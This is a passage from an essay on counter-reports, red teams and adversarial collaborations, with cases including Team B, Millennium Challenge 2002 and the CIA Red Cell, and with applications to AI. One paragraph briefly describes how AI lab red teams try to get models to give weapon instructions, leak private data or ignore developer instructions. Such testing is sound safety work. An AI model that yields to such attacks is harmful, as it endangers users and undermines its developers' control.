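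In *Letter From the Chairman of the President’s Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, set out twelve rules. The agencies' analysts, as Team A, would write that year's estimate as usual. Three B Teams would each take one question: the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, or Soviet strategic objectives. Each would have all the government's information on its question and write independently to the same timetable. The two sides would then exchange drafts, defend them face to face, revise them as they saw fit and comment on each other's work in writing. Cherne stressed twice that nobody should seek a compromise. Finally, a panel of senior readers would review the experiment.

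These were good rules, and most would suit a counter-report today. But they let Bush choose the B Teams in consultation with the board's own committee, so people who thought the estimates too mild helped choose the teams that would test them.

### Why two panels worked quietly and one did not

The three panels compared notes on 9 September 1976, according to the minutes in CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Roland Herbst, speaking for the missile panel, believed that the estimate understated the quality of Soviet guidance instruments. He also said that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design and that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. Jim Drake of the air defence panel thought that Soviet defences could cut an attacking bomber force to perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of its original size. He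 and his colleague Charles Lerch had more data than they could evaluate in the time available, and they interpreted the Soviet training exercises differently.

Both panels had difficult tasks, and both thought the threat was greater than the agencies did. But missile accuracy is measured by the usual distance between the target and where the warhead lands, and better evidence about guidance systems can narrow disagreement about it. A specialist can also concede a point about an instrument without changing his opinion of the Soviet Union. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions and thought these panels had made a constructive contribution. It did not try to judge who was right, so the constructive exchange doesn't prove that the panels' estimates were accurate.

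The third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, had to assess what Soviet leaders wanted. At its first meeting, Pipes said that the board had given it no fixed mandate, "and perhaps that's just as well". The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". In their final report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), they described their task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates held. They acknowledged that they had been picked because they took "a more somber view" of the threat than the agencies. One member was General Graham, who had tried out the devil's advocates two years earlier.

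When evidence is fragmentary, able people can make a good case for several incompatible views, so answering "yes" to the panel's question did little to show which view was true. Like the objections of an advocate who objects to everything, the panel's report could persuade a reader only through its evidence. The intelligence community's own staff found little of it. In their draft review, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they called the panel's alternative view "asserted, not documented".

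The panel's members did argue with one another. When they discussed whether the Soviet Union might have missiles that flew on unusually low paths, Paul Wolfowitz, then at the arms control agency, said the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities. General Jasper Welch answered that they had little to gain by hiding this one. His reply matters because an analyst who always expects concealment can treat missing evidence as a reason for suspicion, as analysts later did with Iraq.

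Pipes's subject was also far more useful to politicians than guidance instruments, about which few voters had an opinion. If the Soviet Union wanted superiority, the arms control talks were probably a mistake and the defence budget was too small. On 2 December the members discussed declassifying the report or publishing articles on its theme to reach a wider audience. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit it. Details reached the press several times, against the orders of both Bush and Cherne, and the Senate committee could not establish who was responsible.

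A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* calls the leak a failed attempt to derail Jimmy Carter's election campaign. The most prominent article, in the New York Times, appeared on 26 December, after Carter had won, though the critic's claim could be true of an earlier leak. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the official estimate to 21 December, so the public attack on it began five days later.

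The agencies also handled the contest badly. They sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and they allowed themselves to be cast as doves, although Team A included a wide range of opinion. Senator Gary Hart, who called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort", pointed out that Team A had more members from the Defense Department than from either the CIA or the State Department.

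### How the claims held up

Pipes's panel mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as one's own side does. American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so their analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. The panel thought Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

| Claim by Pipes's panel | What others found or saw later |
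|---|---|
| The estimates projected American thinking on to Soviet leaders | The staff review upheld this for missile forces but rejected it for some other weapons |
| Their authors played down the build-up partly for policy reasons | The review put the mistakes down to short-sighted analysis |
| Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war | The agencies agreed that Soviet doctrine called for this but disagreed about whether the leaders expected to achieve it |
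| The threat might peak in about 1980–83 | Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in 1979 but did not attack the United States or NATO |
| The Soviet commitment to world domination was "undeviating" | Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989 |

The panel's first claim was its best. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to think that the Soviet Union wanted as many intercontinental missiles as the United States had, but it went on to match the American number. The staff reviewers concluded that the analysts would have been more likely to expect this if they had paid more attention to Soviet military writings.

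The forecasts look worse, though they are hard to judge. The panel called the threat of 1980–83 a possibility, and the danger may have been real even though it never arrived. Gorbachev's choices in 1989 show that the Soviet commitment could change, but they don't prove what Leonid Brezhnev wanted in 1976. A former official quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B* is much harsher, saying that the panel's specific allegations about weapons were "all wrong". The staff review is a better guide because it examines the charges one by one and accepts some of them.

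Early in 1977 the agencies issued a separate estimate of Soviet objectives. Bush explained in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that it presented two lines of argument without requiring the agencies to choose. Both sides agreed that Soviet leaders sought military advantage and had never accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that peace is safe when each country could destroy the other even after being attacked. They disagreed about whether those leaders thought decisive superiority was within reach. One side said they did, while the other gave more weight to the weak Soviet economy, the lag in technology and the quarrel with China. Later events fit the second view better. The disagreement was now much narrower than Pipes's question about what the Soviet Union wanted. Bush said that work on the 1976 estimate had brought out the range of views, but it is unclear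 how much Team B contributed to this.

### The case for Team B

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics for the panel, because the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been misleading. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He added that Team B's views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington within a year. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected to the Senate committee's whole approach, arguing that nobody can judge the quality of two opposing estimates without asking which is true.

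Later defenders make larger claims. In *Team B*, a Commentary magazine article written ten years later, Pipes presents the episode as part of Washington's move away from mutual assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing errors that still distort American assessments of adversaries, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

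Wallop is right about estimates, but people can judge a procedure before they know the answer by asking whether different facts would have led to a different conclusion. Pipes's panel would probably have written a similar report if Soviet aims had been modest, and the Senate committee called the outcome "predetermined" because of who was on the panel. Moynihan's point about respectability, like Pipes's about strategy, is evidence of influence, which a mistaken report can also have. His comparison with the missile gap is stronger, and it also supports a reform that the board didn't consider, because the sceptics of 1962 would have argued that the threat was smaller.

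### Rules for a fair counter-report

A counter-report uses the evidence behind an existing assessment to make the best case against it. The 1976 exercise suggests five rules for commissioning one, whether on missiles or AI.

Competing teams should be asked questions that evidence can answer. A government has to make some judgment about what its adversary wants. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, therefore went too far in thinking it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of strategic objectives could not produce useful results. But the government can break the question into smaller ones that can be checked. A panel could say how many missiles of a given type it expects the Soviet Union to deploy within three years if its leaders want superiority, and how many if they want parity. Team A would do the same, and both teams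 would learn something from the number actually deployed.

**Both teams should have the same evidence and enough time to use it.** Cherne's rules promised the same evidence, but the members of Pipes's panel had at most twelve weeks and admitted that this was "clearly" too short. The teams should also be evenly matched in seniority. Exchanging written arguments before any meeting helps offset differences in rank, because a junior specialist can check a reference as well as a general can.

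**Commissioners should not choose members for their conclusions.** The Senate committee recommended expert groups that were "broadly representative", while Wallop wanted separate teams that each made the best case they could. A representative panel may negotiate the kind of compromise that the exercise is meant to avoid, and a team of advocates will leave out what doesn't suit its case. If the commissioner wants advocates, it is fairest to recruit them openly for both sides and have people from neither side compare the results. Whoever complained about the original assessment should not choose the members of either team.

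**The first team should be required to reply in writing, and its reply should be sent with the counter-report.** A CIA progress memo shows that Team B finished its comments on the estimate while Team A was still preparing its own. Pipes's panel then recommended that future teams report directly to the President and two cabinet secretaries. The agencies could comment afterwards but not review or revise the report. The panel was right that nobody should edit a critic's work, but a President who reads the criticism weeks before the answer may already have made up his mind. The 1976 rules were better on this point because they put both sides' comments in the same volume. If either paper is published, the other should be published at the same time.

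**Contrarian groups should challenge an assessment in both directions.** In March 2005, the official commission on the Iraqi weapons failure said it wanted formal contrarian groups with a licence "to be troublesome", but that they must not argue only for a harder line, which it called a flaw of the Team B exercise. The Bush administration had already set up a separate team, modelled on Team B, to study the links between terrorist groups and their supporters, after White House officials rejected the agencies' threat assessments of Iraq as too conservative. Yet the October 2002 estimate overstated the threat, so it needed challengers who argued that the threat was smaller.

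Challenges that always push in the same direction can bias an agency's estimates without making them more accurate. Suppose an agency's missile counts are 20 too low half the time and 20 too high the other half. The counts are right on average, and the average size of an error is 20. A panel that always argues for a higher number then persuades the agency to add 20 to half of the low counts and half of the high ones. A quarter of the counts are now 20 too low, a quarter are correct, a quarter are 20 too high, and a quarter are 40 too high. The average size of an error is still 20, but the counts are now 10 too high on average.

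Defenders of Team B could answer that the agencies' errors had all been in one direction. Wallop said that the agencies had underestimated Soviet programmes for ten years in a row. If so, a hawkish challenge had more to correct than a dovish one. Whoever commissions a challenge can check such a claim with a method that Pipes's panel proposed. Each major estimate would carry an annex on how the estimates of the previous two to ten years had turned out, written by analysts who were not responsible for them. But the direction of error can change. At the joint meeting in September 1976, one participant said that the underestimates were part of a cycle and followed periods of overestimation.

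## Red teams that take the adversary's side or attack the plan

The panels of 1976 argued on paper about what Soviet leaders wanted. A red team can instead act out the adversary's part to find out how its own side copes. The name comes from the Cold War, when "red" stood for the Soviet Red Army. Micah Zenko, a foreign policy fellow who studied red teams, said at his book launch, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, that the earliest published use he found was in a 1963 column about a Pentagon game on buying a bomber. The game's red team started from the end result and worked backwards, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called the players his devil's advocates.

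People have used the term loosely ever since. It covers at least three jobs:

| Job | Who sits on the team | What the team gets | What it delivers | Who must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating an opponent | People who know how the opponent fights or governs | The opponent's aims and forces, and only the information the opponent would have | Moves in a game | The other side's players, during the game |
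| Attacking one's own plan | Specialists who did not draw up the plan | Access to the plan or system, and permission to break it | A list of weaknesses and how to fix them | The plan's owner, if anyone insists |
| Writing unconventional papers | Generalists from outside the subject | A broad question and licence to depart from the main analysis | A short paper labelled as alternative | Usually nobody |

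The last column explains many of the failures. A player whose fleet is under attack has to respond, but a manager can read a list of weaknesses, agree that it is troubling and do nothing about it.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even in a game, the organisers can overturn a result they don't like. In the summer of 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed new methods of fighting for the American armed forces, held a three-week exercise called Millennium Challenge. Congress had required the exercise, which cost $250 million. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) reconstructs the exercise from the command's final report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

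About 13,500 service members took part in the exercise, which combined live manoeuvres with computer simulation and was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the United States. A red team of 90, led at first by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played an unnamed country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, chose Van Riper himself and announced that the red team had "the ability to win".

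Van Riper wrote his own account right after the exercise, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A researcher requested it in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it, according to the National Security Archive (2024). In Van Riper's account, the organisers at first kept the two sides strictly apart. They cut his computer off from blue's data and filtered the true positions of blue's forces out of his displays. He hid his plans even from the diplomat playing his country's Supreme Leader, and later learned that the diplomat had been hiding his own aims too.

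Blue opened with an ultimatum that red could not accept. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, so Van Riper expected blue to attack and decided to strike first. He sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights, which left blue few radio messages to intercept. When the American ships came within range, his forces fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. By Zenko's account they sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said it took five or ten minutes.

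Blue had already noted in its own intelligence summary that red was training for a simultaneous strike by missiles and aircraft on an important American ship. The day before the attack, red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, and blue did not react.

Kernan now had a practical problem. Real troops were waiting to rehearse a forced landing, and they were available for only 36 hours. He told the controllers, the neutral staff who ran the game, to refloat the ships. In Van Riper's report the controllers ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship, because they needed to leave blue enough to continue. They then restricted red more and more:

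- On 28 and 29 July they changed the rules for night fighting twice. The second version let blue start combat on land at night but not red.
- On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff instead of to him. Red had to place its air defences in the open for blue to destroy, and could not fire on the aircraft bringing in blue's troops.
- The director also refused Van Riper permission to use chemical weapons, saying that this did not fit the character he was playing. Van Riper replied that the character as written plainly included it.
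- On 5 August blue could not muster enough force to take four defended islands, so the controllers had red script a surrender on two of them.

Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the exercise, and blue went on to achieve most of its objectives. Officials then told the press that the exercise had validated all eleven concepts it was testing. In its 752-page final report, the command admitted that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

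Restarting the game was defensible, because the troops had interrupted their normal training to take part and could still learn from landing. But the controllers had decided the second result in advance, so it could not validate the concepts. Running two separate exercises, a free game to test the concepts and a scripted rehearsal for the troops, would have avoided the confusion.

The first result has limits too. Van Riper openly doubted the concepts and set out to beat them. The simulation also had faults, including one that stopped blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. However, a retired naval officer removed all the hits from those missiles and found that red would have sunk only one ship fewer. A single game can show that such an attack might work, but it can't show how often the attack would succeed.

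Van Riper gave six copies of his report to the command's senior leaders and got no reply. Bell, who had lost the fleet, learned more from the exercise than the organisation did. He called it a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea.

### Attacking one's own plan

The US Federal Aviation Administration formed a red team in 1995, with six or seven security specialists who tried to smuggle weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They consistently succeeded and reported how, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes for Zenko's book list this among the failures and misapplications of red teaming, though the failure was the agency's rather than the team's.

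Companies hire similar teams to break into their buildings and computer networks. Zenko says these intruders never fail and keep finding the same weak passwords. If they always get in, a company learns almost nothing from a successful break-in about how its security compares with that of other companies. It learns more from the route the intruders took, which it can then close.

Attacking a judgment is harder, because nobody can demonstrate the weakness by walking through it. In the spring of 2011, American intelligence had found a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use published accounts of the discussion to examine what he could have made of their answers:

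| Source of the estimate | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team hunting him | 95% |
| Most of those present | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| A red team told to question the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Only the lowest figure came from a separate team set up to challenge the rest. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50/50.

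Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single one. If one urn has 40 red marbles in every 100 and another has 80, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 per cent chance of drawing red, the average of the two. If the 80 per cent figure is twice as credible as the other, the chance rises to 67 per cent. Four equally weighted estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average to 69 per cent.

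They add that the red team's figure deserved less weight because the team had instructions to be sceptical. Giving it half the weight of the others raises the average to 73 per cent, and leaving it out raises it to 78. So Obama could have concluded from his advisers' estimates that the odds were clearly better than even, however he treated the red team's figure. These averages don't account for how many people held each of the four figures, and most of the people were near 80 per cent. But they had all read the same intelligence, as Morell pointed out, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent observers.

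The method works only when everyone has the same evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start with a 5 per cent chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, but an analyst who knew both facts should go higher than either. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84 per cent. Anyone who sets up a red team therefore needs to know whether the red team or the main analysts have evidence the other group lacks.

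The spread could also show Obama where the disagreement came from. Morell had worked on the mistaken Iraqi weapons assessments and was wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence, a reason the president could weigh for himself. But to decide whether to wait, Obama also needed to know how far the estimate might move with more information, which the spread did not show. An estimate of 70 per cent might be as good as anyone would get, but if, say, a photograph expected the next week could move it to 95 or 20 per cent, waiting might be worth the risk that bin Laden would move.

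He also could not tell what the red team believed. Its estimate of 30 or 40 per cent reflected both the evidence and the instruction to doubt it, and no reader could separate the two. The team would have been more useful if it had left out the number and concentrated on other explanations for the compound. It might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse, and the red team could have said what each of them would do that bin Laden would not.

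Bin Laden was there, and American forces killed him that May. This does not show that the team leader was right and the red team wrong, since an event with a 40 per cent chance can easily happen. As Friedman and Zeckhauser write elsewhere, the raid's success does not prove that it was a reasonable risk.

### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA set up its Red Cell on 13 September 2001. The night before, CIA director George Tenet had told his senior analysts, "Tell me things others don't", according to a passage from Zenko's book reposted by Isegoria. He wanted papers that made senior officials uncomfortable. The first six or seven members were to write about terrorism, but Tenet chose people who were not experts on it, because experts are the least likely to see another way of framing their subject. A former member says in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* that the unit also took on other subjects after about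 a year.

The unit prints its mandate in the margin of its papers. The CIA's head of analysis has told it to be markedly "out-of-the-box", to make readers think again and to offer them a different view of any subject the agency's analysts cover. WikiLeaks published two of these papers in 2010.

The first, the CIA Red Cell's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (2010), was written when most American analysts were studying attacks on the United States. The Red Cell instead listed Americans who had helped attack other countries, such as David Headley, who scouted targets for the 2008 attack on Mumbai. It then asked what would happen if foreign governments treated the United States the way the United States treated them. They might demand that Washington hand over American suspects, or even seize the suspects on American soil.

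The second, CIA Red Cell's *Afghanistan* (2010), followed the fall of the Dutch government over its troops in Afghanistan. French and German leaders had been able to send more soldiers because few voters cared about the war, although about 80 per cent opposed larger deployments. The Red Cell warned that heavy casualties could turn this indifference into hostility. It suggested that the French might respond to arguments about the plight of Afghan women and refugees, and the Germans to arguments about the danger of terrorism and opium.

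These two papers show how differently a unit can interpret "alternative". The terrorism paper looks at American policy from the outside. The Afghanistan paper challenges one premise, that European apathy would last, but it doesn't question whether the war was worth fighting. It assumes the allies should stay in the war and advises on how to keep them there.

When the terrorism paper leaked, the CIA said that Red Cell papers were "designed to simply provoke thought" (The Register, *Wikileaks publishes secret CIA memo*, 2010). The leaked paper's margin gives telephone numbers for comments and queries, but nothing on the page requires anyone to reply. The CIA has tried to get the papers read by timing them to the president's schedule, because officials ignore papers on problems that aren't worrying them that week.

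At the book launch, Richard Haass, who was in government when the unit began, doubted that it had as much influence as Zenko thought, arguing that people discount a team that calls itself red. Zenko agreed that readers had become used to the unit, much as Israeli officers may have become used to the Control Department. The Council on Foreign Relations notes count the Red Cell's work before the bin Laden raid as a success. If that judgment rests on the raid's outcome, it is weak evidence, for the reason Friedman and Zeckhauser give.

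Zenko said in 2015 that the Red Cell still existed and was well regarded within the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether it still operates in the same form in 2026.

### Conditions of success, and the evidence for them

Zenko's most important condition is support from the person in charge. Without it, he says, a red team will not get money or access, and nobody will act on its findings. The team and the organisation it tests should also agree at the start on what they are trying to protect. Colleagues who work together every day cannot just start thinking differently, so they need outsiders or an outside moderator. Staff must not lose their jobs because a tester walked past them. The leader must be willing to hear bad news and act on it.

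The UK Ministry of Defence gives similar advice in its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a practical guide for civilian and military readers, with one part on methods anyone can use and another on setting up a formal team. WiredGov's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes red teaming as the "independent application" of structured, creative and critical thinking to help an "end user" decide better. A red team therefore needs to sit outside the planning staff and work for a particular user who can answer it. The ministry has a unit that fits this description, the Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the defence secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023).

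Zenko's evidence is case studies and interviews with people who do red teaming. It is good evidence of how red teams work and how organisations ignore them. It is much weaker evidence of what makes them succeed, because he did not compare similar organisations with and without a red team, and most of his interviewees earn their living from red teaming. The handbook is professional guidance based on experience, and it does not test its advice.

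The condition about the boss is also hard to test, because people tend to judge a leader's support afterwards, by whether he acted on the team's findings. Kernan would have seemed an ideal sponsor in July 2002. Support from the top is not always enough either. A review of Zenko's book in War on the Rocks describes how General Jim Amos, then head of the US Marine Corps, met persistent resistance when he tried to introduce red teaming there. One reason, which Zenko gave at another Council on Foreign Relations event, is that officers in a headquarters work side by side for up to 20 hours a day, and a dissenter challenges everyone around him.

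An organisation can make the condition more concrete by deciding before the team starts who will reply, by what date, and who may change the rules. Deciding who may change the rules would have helped Van Riper most.

### Playing China without playing oneself

Mirror-imaging, the mistake Pipes's panel accused the agencies of making, can also affect exercises with a simulated opponent, which are supposed to prevent it. In 2002 the staff modelling blue's attacks assumed that once blue had destroyed red's communications, red would switch to mobile and satellite telephones, which blue could intercept. Van Riper was using couriers instead, and he had to brief the controllers in detail before they stopped expecting him to behave like an American commander. When he complained to Kernan about the new restrictions, Kernan told him that the real enemy "would never have done what you did". If the organisers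 can overrule a move because they consider it out of character, the red team can only confirm their idea of the enemy.

Wargames about AI face the same danger, and there is less history to check them against. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues drew partly on wargames to write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an American and a Chinese project race towards superhuman AI. Players in such games have to decide China's motives themselves or take them from the organisers. A team of American AI researchers playing the Chinese leadership may assume it shares their beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive and how much it will matter, and those beliefs are a large part of why they want to race.

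If the organisers tell the China team to build AGI before the United States does, the team will race whether or not Chinese leaders would. The race in the game is therefore no evidence for the AGI race narrative. The game may still be useful for a narrower question, such as how American officials would react to the theft of a model. The opposite instruction has the same fault, because a team told that China only wants AI for its factories will behave as doubters of the race already expect.

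One way around this is to play the game several times with the same American plan but different Chinese aims. In one version China wants to reach AGI first, in another it wants to spread cheaper AI through its economy, and in a third it mainly fears what the United States will do with a lead. If the plan works in all three, the planners don't need to settle which aim China actually has. If it works only when China is racing, the plan depends on that assumption, and the planners can look for evidence about it outside the game.

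Players who read Chinese policy documents in the original are less likely to fill the gaps with American ideas, though they can share a mistaken view among themselves. The organisers should let the China team depart from its brief but have it record the reason for each important move. Readers can then see whether a decision to race came from something China has said or done, or from what the player would have wanted in China's place.

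Expertise does not guarantee a useful result. US Central Command had a group that impersonated the Islamic State, but according to Zenko, commanders found it little more informative than a good news magazine. He thinks it is easier to imagine an enemy's view than to see the weaknesses in one's own organisation.

### What AI laboratories mean by red teaming

In AI laboratories, a red team usually attacks a model. Testers may try to get it to explain how to make a weapon, reveal private data or ignore its developer's instructions. They give examples of what went wrong to the developer, who can retrain the model, add filters or delay the release. This is close to the meaning in cybersecurity, where a red team has permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security, according to a definition quoted by The Forge, an Australian defence site.

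Red teaming an AI model is the second of the three jobs, applied to a product. Even when done very well, it may not test the company's strategy. A company may build a powerful model quickly because its leaders believe that a Chinese rival is a few months behind, that the first to reach AGI will keep its lead, and that a careful company in front is safer than a careless one. Prompting the model can't show whether any of these beliefs is true. If the testers find a dangerous fault, the leaders may still accept the risk because of the race.

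A company that says it red-teams its systems may therefore never have challenged its reason for building them. To do so, it would have to give a team the plan instead of the model. The team could imagine a future in which the company had hurried and no rival was close behind, then work out which of the company's premises had been wrong and what it could have checked at the time. The team would need the company's intelligence about its competitors, which is probably harder to get than access to a model. It would also need someone senior enough to respond, since it might question the chief executive's decisions.

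## Adversarial collaborations and counter-reports on disputed AI claims

In an adversarial collaboration, people who believe opposing claims work together to test them. A red team instead takes its instructions from whoever commissioned it, and its members may not believe the case they make.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Each side states its claim in words that the other side accepts.
2. Both sides write down which results would change their minds, and by how much.
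3. A neutral party runs the test, or settles disagreements while the two sides run it.
4. Both sides sign the findings, and each writes its own interpretation.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a fuller protocol. An arbiter whom both sides trust records the predictions, so that nobody can later misremember them, and controls the data. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. The three psychologists called the method new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already used a similar one with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

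### Disputes in psychology and neuroscience

Their own dispute was about a famous error. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people about Linda, described as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how closely Linda resembled each description.

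Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording caused the error, at least when people were asked how many women like Linda fitted each description. Some might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" instead, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the new wording but predicted that the error would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions, and the table gives the averages.

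| Other descriptions on the form | Bank tellers | Both, joined by "and" | Both, joined by "and are" | Whose prediction for "and are" was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 | Kahneman's |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 | Hertwig's |
| Five, which participants ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 | Kahneman's |

Hertwig had asked for the second experiment and Kahneman for the third, and each experiment supported the man who had asked for it. Had they worked separately, each could have published the experiment that supported him. Together they found that the effect of the wording depended on whether people saw other descriptions at the same time, which neither had expected. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome it, but they still disagreed about why.

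In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. They found the error for Linda but not for James, the other character in the original study, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

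Kahneman later used the method on one of his own findings. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising, by about the same amount with each doubling of income. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20 per cent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it stopped rising for that group at about $100,000, while for the happiest group it rose faster above that point. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their questions could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

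This is the most successful of the three examples, though it did not fully follow the 2001 protocol. Killingsworth analysed the data himself, whereas the protocol would have given the arbiter control of them. According to a note in the paper, Deaton took no part and readers should not assume he endorses its conclusions. In disputes between large camps, the people who sign a joint finding likewise cannot commit their colleagues to it.

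Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a network of brain cells influences itself, and its supporters think this network is mainly at the back of the brain. In global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this. Leading supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions and the pass/fail criteria, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked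 at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols.

Each theory failed an important test that its own supporters had accepted. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the second was mostly missing. The neutral researchers still gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Supporters of each theory wrote their own interpretations, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on measuring consciousness, says the workspace theorists also published their own reading of the data.

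The dispute continued after the results came in, partly because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test. The teams instead tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and a theorist can give up the location and keep the core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, describes a related problem. When researchers look for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up with one that matters little to any of the theories.

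Agreeing on the measurements beforehand did help readers distinguish the results of the agreed test from those of later exploration. The agreed measure of connections between distant brain areas supported neither theory. The researchers then tried another measure, and results from electrodes inside patients' skulls fitted workspace theory better. But only 12 of those electrodes were in the visual areas that mattered to the rival theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

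People who have tried adversarial collaboration rarely report being converted to the opposing view. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results favoured the opponent. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and almost all would try the method again. However, all of them had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey leaves out people who gave up.

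### The study of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried the method on AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

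The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
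|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

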